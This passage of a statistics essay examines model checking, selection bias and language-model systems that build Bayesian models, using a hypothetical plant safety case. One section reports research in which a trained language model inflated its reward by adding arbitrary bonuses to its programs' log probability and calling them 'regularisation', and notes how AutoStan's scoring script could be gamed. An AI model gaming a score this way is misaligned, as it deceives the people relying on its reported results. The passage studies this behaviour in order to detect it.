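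The multiplier ε serves the same purpose as the breakdown share c in the plant's model, since both account for rare failures with a separate cause. Nobody has established the cause in golf. Readers of Gelman's post suggested that players occasionally botch an easy putt, or that bumps in the green deflect slow balls. The modellers could estimate ε only because they had data on hundreds of thousands of short putts.

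It is also hard to tell when a model is finished. The original case study considered estimating Broadie's values of one and three feet from the data and concluded, "In practice, no way." Gelman and Vehtari later estimated them using tighter priors and a different error term, which raised the leave-one-out score by 12.6, with a standard error of 4.5. Their notebook fits eleven models, nine of them to the same 31 success rates, and does not test the final versions on a third data set.

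### Forking paths

In 2013, Gelman and the statistician Eric Loken described the problem with such revisions as a "garden of forking paths". Even an analyst who runs only one analysis may have chosen it because of the data, and would have run a different one on different data. A 5% error rate covers all the data sets that might have occurred, so it also depends on the analyses the analyst would have run on the data sets that didn't occur.

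Suppose the plant is in reality B and the engineers have 100 days of records. They will keep the Poisson model unless they see a breakdown, in which case they will add a breakdown term. With 200 faults and no breakdown on record, the Poisson model gives a ten-fault day a probability of 0.000053, and the posterior probability that the risk is below the limit is 92%. About nine in ten 100-day records contain no breakdown, so the engineers would certify the plant most of the time, although its true risk is ten times the limit. They ran only one analysis and their rule was sensible, but the 92% doesn't account for their using the data to choose the model.

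If the model had included the breakdown term from the start, with the beta(1, 999) prior, the proof would have failed whether or not the record contained a breakdown.

What prompts a revision can also bias it. Gelman and colleagues' 2020 election forecast for *The Economist* at one point gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. That seemed too high to them, so they searched the code, found bugs, made other improvements and arrived at 98%. They admit they might never have looked for the bugs if the forecast had seemed plausible. Engineers who search for bugs only when a safety proof fails will tend to remove the errors that overstate the risk and leave the ones that understate it.

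### The best of twenty models

Trying many models and keeping the best makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 models predict equally well, and their estimated scores have independent normal errors of equal size. The highest score then exceeds its true value by the expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws, which is about 1.9 standard errors. For K models, a good approximation is

Φ⁻¹((K − 0.375) / (K + 0.25))

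A similar problem affects repeated checks. A correct model passes one check at the 5% level with probability 0.95, so it passes 20 independent checks with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. At least one check flags it the other 64% of the time.

| Number of models or checks | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 23% |
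| 20 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | nearly 100% |

Few people would fit a thousand models by hand, but a language model that revises a program automatically could.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety bound. Suppose each of 20 models gives an independent, unbiased estimate of the plant's risk and a 95% upper bound, all equally precise. If the engineers report the model with the lowest estimate, they also report the lowest bound. That bound is above the true risk only if all 20 bounds are, which happens 36% of the time. The chosen model's own output would not show this drop from 95%.

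These figures are upper estimates for most real comparisons, because models scored on the same data tend to make similar errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the excess for 20 models falls from 1.9 standard errors to 0.6. The excess can still matter, because with independent errors of 2.5 nats each, the best of 20 equal models would appear about 4.7 nats better than it is. The R package loo attaches a warning only to differences below 4.

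Yann McLatchie and Aki Vehtari study this selection-induced bias in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023). They find that it is negligible with few candidates, but grows as candidates are added and when each choice builds on the last, as in a search that adds one predictor at a time. Their correction uses the expected maximum, as above, and needs far less computing than repeating the whole selection inside a second layer of cross-validation. It estimated the bias reliably in their numerical experiments. Its assumptions can fail, so they supply a diagnostic to check them. The loo package uses their method when comparing more than 11 models, and warns if chance alone could explain the best model's lead.

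Gelman and colleagues recommend projection for choosing among many predictors. The modeller fits one model with all the predictors, then looks for a smaller model that reproduces its predictions. The smaller models aren't fitted to the data separately, so they are less likely to fit noise.

### Does growing a model avoid the problem?

Gelman and colleagues accept that revision uses some of the data twice, but they argue that their workflow avoids the worst of the overfitting. When a model fits badly, they reconsider an assumption and, where possible, add information about the subject, rather than search for the best score. A commenter on the blog post *More golf putting* (2019) makes the same argument. If fitting the existing data were the only goal, a modeller could match it perfectly by giving every putt its own parameter, but parameters such as control over angle and distance have to make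 sense.

They also prefer to expand a model until it contains the alternatives. The negative binomial does this for the plant. Its variance is μ + μ²/r, where μ is the mean and r is a parameter, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as r grows. Engineers who start with the negative binomial don't have to choose between the two after a check, because the posterior for r shows how much extra variance the records support. *Reviews of our Bayesian Workflow book*, a 2026 blog post, contrasts such "continuous model expansion" with the "misguided idea" of assigning posterior probabilities to models.

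The larger model needs more data to pass. The Poisson model could pass after 100 days because it assumed that the extra variance was zero. With a mean of 2, the negative binomial reaches the limit of 0.0001 when its variance is only 6% above the mean. On 100 days of truly Poisson records, the ratio of variance to mean has a standard deviation of 14%. By a rough calculation, the engineers would need more than four years of records to rule out 6% of extra variance, even at a plant that had none.

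Critics of iterative model building take their main argument from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she holds that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. If a modeller keeps expanding a model until it passes a check, the model was certain to pass in the end, so the check isn't a severe test. Advocates of pre-registration, where researchers publish their analysis plan before seeing the data, similarly want at least one test that the revisions could not have influenced.

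Gelman and colleagues, who also cite Mayo, reply that a model whose assumptions have survived severe tests is often more trustworthy than "a preregistered model that has not been tested at all". In their later article on statistical workflow, however, they concede that expanding a model whenever it misfits excludes "certain legitimate but unlikely data patterns", so the final model is no longer correct even in theory. They still expect larger models and averaging to work better than trying to describe the whole revision process mathematically.

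The reply is a fair defence of exploration, but a safety case can include both a revised model and a planned test. The engineers can revise the model as much as they like, then freeze it along with the test statistics and thresholds, and test it on records collected afterwards. The golf case supports this order. Thinking about the physical process produced the better model, but new data were needed to show that it failed on long putts.

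### Records that the revisions have not touched

If waiting for new records would take too long, the engineers can set some aside at the start. The holdout predictive checks described earlier use such records to test a single fit. Here the engineers must also keep them out of every plot, check and comparison that might prompt a revision. A hundred held-back days would usually be enough for the variance check to expose reality A, but not reality B. If the model fails, the engineers will revise it in response, and the held-back records will then have influenced the model.

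Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to use such records repeatedly in *The reusable holdout* (2015). An algorithm keeps the held-back data, and the analyst sees only its answers:

1. The analyst computes an average on the training data, such as a model's accuracy, and submits it.
2. The algorithm compares it with the same average on the held-back data.
3. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the algorithm returns the training value, which reveals very little about the held-back data.
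4. If they disagree, it returns the held-back value with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst needs new data.

Dwork and colleagues tested the reusable holdout on data with random labels, so that no classifier could be right more than half the time. An analyst who repeatedly used an ordinary holdout to pick predictors would have seen over 60% accuracy. With the reusable holdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

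The algorithm's drawback is a less precise answer. The threshold and the noise have to be small compared with the quantity being checked, which requires many observations. This may be practical for a model's average score, but not for the probability in the plant's specification. A single ten-fault day in 1,000 held-back days is a share of 0.001, which is ten times the limit even before the algorithm adds noise.

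### Keeping more than one model

Instead of picking a winner, the engineers can average the candidates' predictions. Stacking, which Yao and colleagues also used for chains that don't mix, chooses non-negative weights w_k that add up to 1 and maximise the leave-one-out score of the combined prediction:

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i | y_−i)

Here p_k is the prediction of model k. Gelman and colleagues prefer this to traditional Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by its posterior probability. That probability can depend heavily on parts of the prior that hardly affect predictions. For example, if a model has three parameters that the data determine well, widening their priors from normal(0, 10) to normal(0, 100) would divide the model's weight relative to the others by about 1,000 but barely change its predictions.

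Multiverse analysis keeps the results separate. The modeller lists the defensible options for each decision, fits every combination and shows how the conclusion varies. Four likelihoods for the plant, three priors, independent or correlated days, and a breakdown term or none would already give 48 models. So many results can overwhelm a reader, and bad models appear beside good ones. Riha, Siccha and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis*, propose to narrow the set by stated rules:

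1. Write down the modelling choices and create all the combinations.
2. Fit every model and compare the simulations from each with the data.
3. Estimate each model's predictive score and check that the estimate is reliable.
4. Remove models that are clearly inferior, and repair promising ones whose computation failed.
5. Repeat if necessary, then compare the conclusions of the models that remain.

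Riha and colleagues argue that people can agree on such rules more easily than on which modelling choices are justified. Filtering still uses the data to select models, but removing only the clearly bad ones is a milder selection than keeping only the model with the best score. On the 100 days of data from reality A, the filter would remove the Poisson model and keep the three likelihoods with extra variance, all of which imply that the plant exceeds its limit.

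Averaging and filtering can lead to opposite verdicts in reality B. On a typical 100-day record without a breakdown, the model that allows for breakdowns scores slightly below the Poisson model every day, so stacking gives it a weight of zero and the combined risk estimate meets the specification. A filter that removes only clearly inferior models would keep the breakdown model. The engineers would then have to report its risk estimate of about 0.001 next to the Poisson model's 0.00005 and explain why they believe the lower figure.

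## Let language models build and criticise the model

Box's loop is the cycle of building a model, fitting it, criticising it and starting again. Statisticians call it that after a 1962 article by George Box and William Hunter. The computer scientist David Blei named a 2014 article after the steps, *Build, compute, critique, repeat*. The plant's engineers completed the loop once when they fitted the Poisson model, saw it fail the variance check and replaced it with the negative binomial. Software has long done the fitting, but building and criticising the model required someone who knew both statistics and the subject. Several research groups have now tried giving those two steps to language models.

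### One language model in two roles

Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, built a system that repeats three steps:

1. As modeller, a language model (GPT-4V) receives the data, a description of them and the best programs from the previous round. It then writes new programs in PyMC, a Python library that does much the same job as Stan.
2. PyMC fits each program, and the system computes its leave-one-out score.
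3. As critic, a language model receives the best programs, their scores, and the means and variances of their simulated data. It writes advice for the next round.

They tested it on four public data sets: the eight schools, the ages and lengths of 27 dugongs, death rates after heart surgery on babies at 12 hospitals, and counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura from 1964 to 2003. They used three versions of each, with real data, simulated data, and simulated data with all descriptive names removed. In 9 of the 12 comparisons, the system's program predicted about as well as one written by a human expert. It did worse than the expert's program on two versions of the falcon data and on the hospital data without descriptive names.

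"About as well" means the scores differed by less than four standard errors, a lenient standard for data sets this small. The critic also worked from summaries the researchers had fixed in advance. A simulated variance of 2 against a real variance of 3.8 would be enough to reject the plant's Poisson model, but checking only the mean and variance would miss many other faults.

### Criticisms that have to pass a test

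A language model asked to find faults in a statistical model will usually name some, whether or not they exist. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) therefore requires each criticism to be stated as a test statistic. GPT-4-turbo receives the program and a description of the data, but not the data themselves, and writes 24 statistics as short Python functions. Ordinary software computes a posterior predictive p-value for each statistic and multiplies it by 24, a Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of even one false alarm. A language model then explains in words the criticisms that are still significant after the correction.

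Suppose the 24 statistics for the plant's 100-day record from reality A included three from the earlier table. The p-value for days without a fault would rise from 0.006 to 0.14, and the one for the worst day from 0.03 to 0.72, so both criticisms would be dropped although both are true. The criticism based on the variance ratio would be kept, with a p-value below 0.00024. The published rule also misses statistics whose real value is too low, because it flags only those whose real value is too high.

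To measure the error rates, Li, Vajipey and colleagues generated data from three known processes and paired them with either the correct model or a deficient one. One pairing, a Poisson model with negative binomial data, was the same problem as the plant's. The share of correct models that CriticAL flagged stayed close to the chosen threshold. It detected more of the deficient models than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and the variance, did at every false-alarm rate. However, these were common faults with standard tests, such as kurtosis for heavy tails, so the results are little evidence of how well CriticAL would detect a fault as specific to one site as a shared power supply.

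The filter also led to better revisions. For simulated data on radon in houses, the first model left out the floor on which each measurement was taken. At a threshold of 0.01, the filter kept five of CriticAL's 20 criticisms, and four of them identified the missing variable. A language model that criticised the same model without tests gave generic advice, and the programs revised on that advice often included every available variable, relevant or not.

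On real data sets, CriticAL's criticisms led to a program that beat the original by more than one standard error in 94% of cases and by more than two in 82%. Part of this improvement comes from selection, because Li, Vajipey and colleagues report the best of several revisions. If ten revisions were no better than the original and their errors were independent, the best could still appear about 1.5 standard errors ahead, so the 82% figure is more trustworthy.

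### An agent that edits Stan code

The 2024 systems used language models far weaker than today's. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) gives the whole job to a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 56 lines of general instructions and no separate critic. The agent edits a Stan file and runs a script that fits the model and returns its score on held-out data and the sampler's diagnostics. The agent then keeps or reverts the change. It stops after three failures in a row or 20 versions.

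The score is the average negative log probability per held-out observation, so lower is better:

| Data | First program | Best program | True process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with outliers, 500 observations | 2.159 | 1.226 | 1.144 |
| 20 groups of 40 observations | 1.4036 | 1.4014 | 1.4039 |
| 15 groups, each with its own slope | 1.818 | 1.274 | 1.263 |
| German football results | 1.566 | 1.543 | unknown |

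The most impressive result is in the first row, where about 6% of the training observations were extreme outliers. The agent first switched to a heavy-tailed distribution and a curved mean, which removed most of the error, and later wrote a mixture with a separate component for the outliers. Estimating that component's spread raised R-hat to 1.52, so the agent fixed the spread at 10 and the chains converged again. The final program predicted slightly better than TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, which scored 1.25.

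The outlier component has the same form as the plant's breakdown term, but the agent had about 30 outliers to learn from, whereas a typical 100-day record from reality B contains no breakdowns.

*AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026) automates a different step, writing the sampler. The user describes a model in plain language, and an existing coding agent divides the model's parameters into blocks and assigns each block a sampling algorithm that the system's developers have already validated. One set of checks compares the agent's reading of the model with what the user meant, and another tests the finished code. The system avoids algorithms that would require the agent to derive a formula, because mistakes in the derivation are hard to detect. All these checks concern the code, so a correctly sampled Poisson model of the plant would pass them even if it described the plant badly.

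### Choosing the next experiment

The systems described so far work with the data they are given. *BoxingGym* (2025) is a benchmark for agents that also choose what to measure. Each of its environments is a hidden probabilistic program with unknown parameters θ. The agent picks an experimental design d and receives an outcome y drawn from p(y | θ, d). In a psychology environment, for example, d could be the questions a participant is asked and y the answers.

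*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) combines this with inference over many models. The agent keeps a pool of candidate models, each weighted by the probability it gives to the data so far. It runs the experiment whose outcome should best distinguish between them, then updates the weights. It uses a language model (GPT-5.6-Luna in the main experiments) only to propose additions to the pool when the best model predicts badly.

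In one of Murphy's benchmarks, the agent has to find the rate laws of 57 simulated chemical reactions. Here are three examples, each after 15 experiments. The agent recovered a standard enzyme law with an error of 0.002, where the pass threshold is 0.05. For a more complicated law, it found the right formula with three unnecessary factors attached, and still passed with an error of 0.033. In the third example, the true law was a power of the concentration, but the agent proposed a curve that levels off. It failed with an error of 0.115, while a competing system had an error of 0.018. Murphy reports that the agent generally needs fewer experiments than the alternatives.

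In reality B, this design would not call the language model when the engineers need it most. The Poisson model predicts well on a record without a breakdown, so nothing triggers a request for new models. The agent also would not choose an experiment on the power supply, because no model in the pool includes a power supply.

### Averaging over a thousand programs

Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, generates the alternatives at the start. Llama-3.3-70B writes 1,024 Stan programs from one description of the problem, Stan fits those that compile, and the final answer is a weighted average:

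p(z | y) ≈ Σ_k w_k p(z | y, program k), with w_k ∝ p(y | program k)

Here z is the quantity of interest and y is the data. In one problem, a user had recorded rain on 8 of 22 days, including the last three, and wanted a forecast for the next day. A plain average of the programs gave a 57% chance of rain. The weighted average gave 79%, mostly because of one program that allowed for spells of wet weather. Across problems, the share of usable programs ranged from 97% to 0.4%, with the lowest share for a problem about the density of gold along a rod.

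One program often gets nearly all the weight. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) generated 250 programs with Qwen2.5 Coder 32B for each of three problems about losses from natural disasters. Domke's method gave the top program a weight of at least 0.998 on all three problems. Stacking with a penalty for moving far from Domke's weights reduced the top program's weight to between 0.59 and 0.76, and the combined predictions were equally good on ten held-out counties. Bhide and colleagues note that the mixture still depends on the quality and diversity of the programs.

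In the plant example, the verdict can depend on how diverse the programs are. Suppose a language model writes many programs to model the faults. Some include a breakdown term with the beta(1, 999) prior, and the rest are plain Poisson. After 100 days with 200 faults and no breakdown, each breakdown program has 0.91 times the weight of a Poisson program. The breakdown programs put the risk of a ten-fault day at about 0.00096, and the Poisson programs put it at 0.000053. The weighted average exceeds the limit of 0.0001 only if more than about 6% of the programs contain a breakdown term, so the verdict would depend on how often one language model happens to write such a term. Unpenalised stacking would be worse, because it would give the breakdown programs no weight however many there were.

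The engineers should therefore treat the programs as a list of alternatives for the sensitivity analysis instead of averaging them. Automation helps most here, because someone has to propose the alternatives, and Domke generated 1,024 programs in 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. If a language model includes a common cause in 1% of its fault models, a batch of 20 will lack it about four times in five, but a batch of 1,024 will almost certainly contain it. One such program is enough to make the engineers ask about the power supply.

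### Overfitting the held-out score

AutoStan's agent saw the held-out score after every edit, and Dürr's own results show the drawback. In the data with 20 groups of 40, the true noise was normal and equally large in every group. The agent's best program wrongly gave each group heavy-tailed noise of a different size, yet it scored slightly better than the true process. When the agent removed the heavy tails as a check, the score got worse by 0.002, which seemed to confirm them. In the data with varying slopes, the agent added a bend to each line that the true process did not have.

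Dürr attributes both results to repeated optimisation against one test set and suggests cross-validation or changing the test set periodically. The reusable holdout from the previous section addresses the same problem.

The false gain was about 0.5 nats over 200 observations and would hardly affect ordinary predictions. A false gain that small could still matter a great deal for the plant, because the negative binomial and lognormal versions score almost equally well but give different probabilities of a twenty-fault day. An agent that accepts every small improvement in score would choose between them largely by chance.

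### A critic with the same blind spots

Suppose the modeller leaves out a common cause in 30% of its attempts and the critic overlooks the omission 30% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the omission goes unnoticed in 9% of attempts. If both come from the same gap in one language model's knowledge, they can coincide, like the failures of two heat sensors that share a power feed, and the omission goes unnoticed in up to 30% of attempts.

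The falcon data provide the best evidence that the names in a dataset can lead a language model to propose a worse model. When the names identified the data as falcon counts, Li, Fox and Goodman's system proposed logistic growth, a standard model in ecology. A logistic growth curve can't reproduce the fall in numbers at the start of the record, and the critic's advice did not lead the system away from logistic growth. On the simulated counts, the system scored −179 with the names. Without them, it fitted a plain polynomial and scored −136, compared with −130 for the expert's program.

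CriticAL's p-values filter out faults that the language model invents, but they can't reveal faults that it overlooks. Its experiments also used planted faults, so they don't show how often a critic misses the mistakes that language models tend to make. Engineers could measure this by planting omissions found in generated programs and comparing how often critics from different developers miss them.

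### Data the language model already knows

The eight schools data date from 1981, and textbooks have used them ever since, so a language model that writes the right program for them may have memorised it. Simulating new data only partly solves this problem, because Li, Fox and Goodman simulated from the expert's own model, which the language model may also have seen. Removing the names is a stricter test. Without them, the system still found a hierarchical model for the eight schools, but it fitted an ordinary regression to the hospital data and scored −64, while the expert's model scored −40.

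Given the football results with anonymous column names, AutoStan's agent still recognised a "sports-style matchup dataset" from the number of teams and the small paired counts. This knowledge is useful in practice, but it makes the result a poor guide to how the agent would handle an unfamiliar process. Domke wrote new problems for his experiments and asks others not to reuse them with language models trained on data from after 21 April 2025, when the paper became public.

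The plant's records are presumably private, so memorised answers are unlikely to spoil a check there. The risk is that engineers will expect the same success rates at their plant as on famous data sets.

### Programs that nobody reads

Dürr argues that a person can always read the final Stan program and judge whether an improvement makes sense. This is an advantage over a neural network only if someone reads the program, and even then the code can be misleading.

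Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write PyMC programs that model the results of three coin tosses. The reward was the log probability that each program reported for the data. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a correctly computed reward cannot exceed zero. But some programs received rewards between 7 and 20, mostly by adding an arbitrary bonus to their score. Some of these programs labelled the bonus "regularisation", the name of a legitimate technique.

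Programs of this kind appeared within five training steps in both runs. The construct used to add a bonus eventually appeared in about 4% of valid programs, while fewer than 1% of programs from seven untrained language models contained any such trick. Only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs earned a reward above zero, but a search that keeps the highest-scoring program would choose one of those 106.

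Nobody has reported this behaviour from AutoStan, whose agent was not trained on the score, but AutoStan's design would allow it. The agent can't open the test data, but the script passes the test responses to the agent's program, which calculates its own score. A program that returned a large constant for every observation would therefore get the best score.

Karwowski and colleagues detect the trick by adding up the reported probabilities of all eight possible results, which must sum to 1. They also built SafeStan, a checker that allows each data value to count only once and forbids arbitrary additions to the score. About 62% of 1,163 existing Stan models satisfy its rules with at most minor changes. Mixtures written out by hand are a common reason for rejection, so the plant's breakdown model might need rewriting. A checker like this replaces only part of the reading, since it doesn't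 test whether the faults at a plant are independent.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

If a language model has built or revised the plant's fault model, the reviewer should ask for:

- The complete log of versions, including the rejected ones, with their scores and the number of times the agent consulted the held-out records.
- A score on records that neither the agent nor its scoring script has used. The program should give a probability for every possible count before each day, and separate code should check that they add up to 1 and look up the one that occurred.
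- The prompts, and the results of a second run without descriptive names and with a critic from another developer.
- The critic's detection rate on simulated plant records with planted faults, including extra variance and rare breakdowns.
- The risk estimate from every program that passed the checks, including those the agent discarded over a fraction of a nat.
- An explanation, written and signed by an engineer who knows the plant, of each assumption in the final program and each term that contributes to its log probability.

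## Find what the available data cannot show

The checks on the records detected reality A within 100 days. In reality B, about 90% (0.999^100) of 100-day records contain no breakdown, and no statistic can distinguish them from the records of a plant where the Poisson model is true.

This limits the power of every possible check. In reality B, a check that rejects a true Poisson model 5% of the time can at best reject the model on all of the 9.5% of records that include a breakdown, and it will reject the model on 5% of the rest. Its power is therefore at most 14%.

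On a record with no breakdowns, the Poisson model's log score also beats the true model's, though only by 100 × −ln(0.999), or 0.1 nats. The gain is almost the same every day, so the usual standard error of the difference is close to zero, and the normal approximation would make it seem nearly certain that the wrong model predicts better. The only protection here is the loo package's warning about differences below 4. One breakdown would reverse the result, because the Poisson model would lose about 21 nats that day.

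### The rule of three

A quiet record does limit how common breakdowns can be. If each day has a breakdown with probability p, then n days pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons and credited it to Hanley. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above about 10%.

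| Days without a breakdown | Chance of such a record in reality B | 95% upper bound on the daily rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 (8 years) | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 (82 years) | about 1 in 10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 |

If the plant were in reality B, the engineers would therefore probably find out within a few years. Showing that a plant is safe takes much longer. It takes 82 years without a breakdown to show that the breakdown rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and the engineers need an even lower bound, because ordinary days already account for 0.0000465 of the 0.0001 that the specification allows. To show that breakdowns stay within the remaining 0.0000535, they would need about 56,000 days, or 153 years, without one.

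An operator with 20 plants could collect that many days in under eight years. Pooling the plants' data assumes that they all have the same breakdown rate and that their breakdowns are unrelated. The rule also assumes that the rate is the same every day. If the power supply fails only in heat waves, a mild year provides almost no evidence about how often it fails.

The bounds become too pessimistic when engineers add them up, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes. If none of ten kinds of breakdown occurs in 1,000 days, each kind has an upper bound of 0.3%, and the bounds add up to 3%. But the record contains no breakdown of any kind, so the same rule gives 0.3% for all ten together. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations, and prefers a prior that honestly represents what people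 know. Such a prior would avoid the false pessimism, but the answer would then depend heavily on the prior chosen, as it did for the two engineers who disagreed by a factor of 11.

### No test of a mean without a limit on the tails

The rule of three works because a day either has a breakdown or doesn't, so no single day can count for more than 1. If the specification had instead limited the plant's average daily financial loss, the records alone would have set no upper bound on that average.

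This follows from a theorem in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956), which shows that without assumptions about the tails, no finite sample yields a useful test about a mean. If a test wrongly rejects a true value of the mean at most 5% of the time, it also rejects a false one at most 5% of the time, however far off that value is, so it serves the engineers no better than ignoring the records and rejecting at random one time in twenty.

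The proof uses the same trick as reality B. Suppose the plant loses $1,000 on an average day, and then add an accident that costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each day. The average loss rises to about $11,000 a day, but 99.9% of 100-day records don't contain the accident and look the same as before. A rarer and costlier accident could raise the average to any figure and be even harder to detect. Collecting more data doesn't help, because however long the record is, an accident could be too rare to be likely to appear in it. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) applies the argument to quantities that can't be negative, such as losses, and shows that no nontrivial upper confidence bound on their mean exists without further restrictions.

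The engineers can get around the theorem only by assuming something about the tail. If they know that the plant can't lose more than $50 million in a day, 100 days without an accident limit the contribution of accidents to 3% of that. The resulting bound of $1.5 million a day is valid but hardly useful.

### What more data does to a wrong model

As Jewson explained, more data makes the posterior of a wrong model settle on the parameter value closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, trace this result back to Berk in 1966. If g(y) is the real probability of y faults and p(y; λ) is the probability under a Poisson model with rate λ, the divergence is

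KL = Σ g(y) ln( g(y) / p(y; λ) )

Each term in the divergence is weighted by g(y), how often y occurs in reality, so common events matter most. In reality B, the Poisson model's failure to predict breakdowns contributes about 21 nats per breakdown, but with a weight of 1 in 1,000 this adds only 0.02 to the divergence. Setting the rate of ordinary faults at 2.3 instead of 2 would increase the divergence by the same amount, even though that error would overstate the risk of a ten-fault day by a factor of three, while leaving out the breakdowns understates it by a factor of more than 20.

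The closest Poisson distribution to reality B has a rate of 2.018, the average number of faults per day. After 100,000 days, or 274 years, the record would contain about 100 breakdowns. The posterior standard deviation of the rate would have fallen to 0.0045, but the model would still put the probability of a ten-fault day at 0.00005, half the limit. You could see that the model is wrong by looking at the worst days in the record, but not by looking at the posterior.

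A more flexible family gets closer to the true distribution, but not necessarily close enough. By a rough calculation, a negative binomial fitted to the same endless record would converge to a probability of about 0.00016. This is above the limit, so the safety proof would rightly fail, but it is less than a sixth of the true figure. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that the posterior concentrates near the closest available distributions even in models with infinitely many parameters.

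In reality A, the posterior is too narrow, so the Poisson model's 95% interval for the average fault rate contains the true average only 83% of the time, however long the record is. In the 2012 paper's example, a normal model assumes a variance of 1 but the data have a different variance, so the true coverage of a 95% interval can be close to 0% or 100%.

### Conditions never met and actions never taken

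Reality B would eventually show up in the records, but some errors never would, because the records contain no days on which the right and wrong models make different predictions.

For example, suppose the plant's supervisors have done maintenance on every quiet day, when they could spare the machines, and never on busy days. Quiet days averaged one fault and busy days three. One causal model attributes the difference to maintenance, and another to workload. The new AI scheduler plans to run the plant at full load every day and do maintenance every night.

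| | Quiet day with maintenance | Busy day without it | Busy day with it | Ten or more faults under the new schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance lowers the rate | 1 fault | 3 faults | 1 fault | 1 day in 9 million |
| A light workload lowers the rate | 1 fault | 3 faults | 3 faults | 1 day in 900 |

The two models give every past record exactly the same probability, so the leave-one-out comparison does not favor either model after 100 days, and would not after 100 years. Under the new schedule, however, their risk estimates differ by a factor of almost 10,000, and only one of them meets the specification.

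The same thing can happen with conditions that nobody chose. One model might predict that faults rise steadily with temperature, while another also predicts a jump above 38 °C, where the cooling system reaches its capacity. If the plant has never been hotter than 35 °C, its records can't distinguish the two models.

An AI scheduler makes such cases more likely because it looks for schedules that people haven't tried. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned world models, points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In its hypothetical example, a robot's world model has lost track of a hidden obstacle and predicts a clear path, so the planner selects that path. At the plant, a scheduler that relied on the maintenance model would pick full production with nightly maintenance, because the model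 predicts that this schedule gives the most output for the fewest faults. That prediction depends on the one assumption that the records can't support.

### Forecasting the 2020 US election

Gelman and colleagues' election forecast for *The Economist*, the one in which they found bugs, competed with a forecast from Nate Silver's team at the website FiveThirtyEight. The two teams disagreed publicly about the tails, and past elections could do little to settle the disagreement. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) note in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that a one-in-20 event should occur only once in 80 years of presidential elections. A 95% interval therefore depends on assumptions about the tails that nobody can check directly against past data.

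The *Economist* model used normally distributed errors. In the summer, its builders also tried a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. This hardly changed the 2020 forecast or the results of refitting the model to the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections, so they kept the simpler normal distribution. At that point Joe Biden's chance of winning was about 85%. As his lead held through the campaign, a tie in the popular vote moved to about three standard deviations from the forecast. The probability beyond that point is 0.1% under a normal distribution and 2% under the t distribution. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, Gelman writes that they should have chosen the t distribution, though he adds that the switch would have changed the full model's forecast by much less than these two figures suggest. The plant's engineers face the same choice between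 the negative binomial and lognormal versions, which fit the records equally well but give different probabilities for twenty-fault days.

*Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* reports that nearly 10% of 150 past state results fell outside the model's 95% intervals. Three had p-values of 0.00017, which should occur only about once in 6,000 predictions. The model's builders had missed the problem because they were watching the national totals and the swing states, not Hawaii or Wyoming. A commenter who reran the test found worse calibration and an error in the published code, but one of the builders maintained that the plotted figures were correct.

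FiveThirtyEight's model had wider tails, but Gelman thought they were wide for the wrong reason. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) examined 40,000 simulated elections that the website had released. Donald Trump won Alaska in 80% of the simulations in which he lost New Jersey, but in only 58% of those in which he won it. His vote shares in Washington and Mississippi had a correlation of −0.42. Gelman argued that an upset in New Jersey would almost certainly be part of a national swing or a national polling error, which should raise Trump's chances in Alaska too. He guessed that the correlations between states were too low, so that errors cancelled out in the national average and the modellers had to widen each state's forecast to compensate.

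Silver replied that the correlations came from detailed data on voters and that Gelman's complaints were "more debatable than wrong". Some of Gelman's readers agreed with Silver, since a huge upset in one state might have a local cause. Gelman's argument seems stronger, but it rests on reasoning about where polling errors come from, because no recent election resembles the one in dispute. Gelman also pointed out that a correlation matrix mostly reflects the middle of the distribution and can be inaccurate in the tails. Reality B is an extreme case, because its machines have uncorrelated faults on ordinary days but all fail together in a breakdown.

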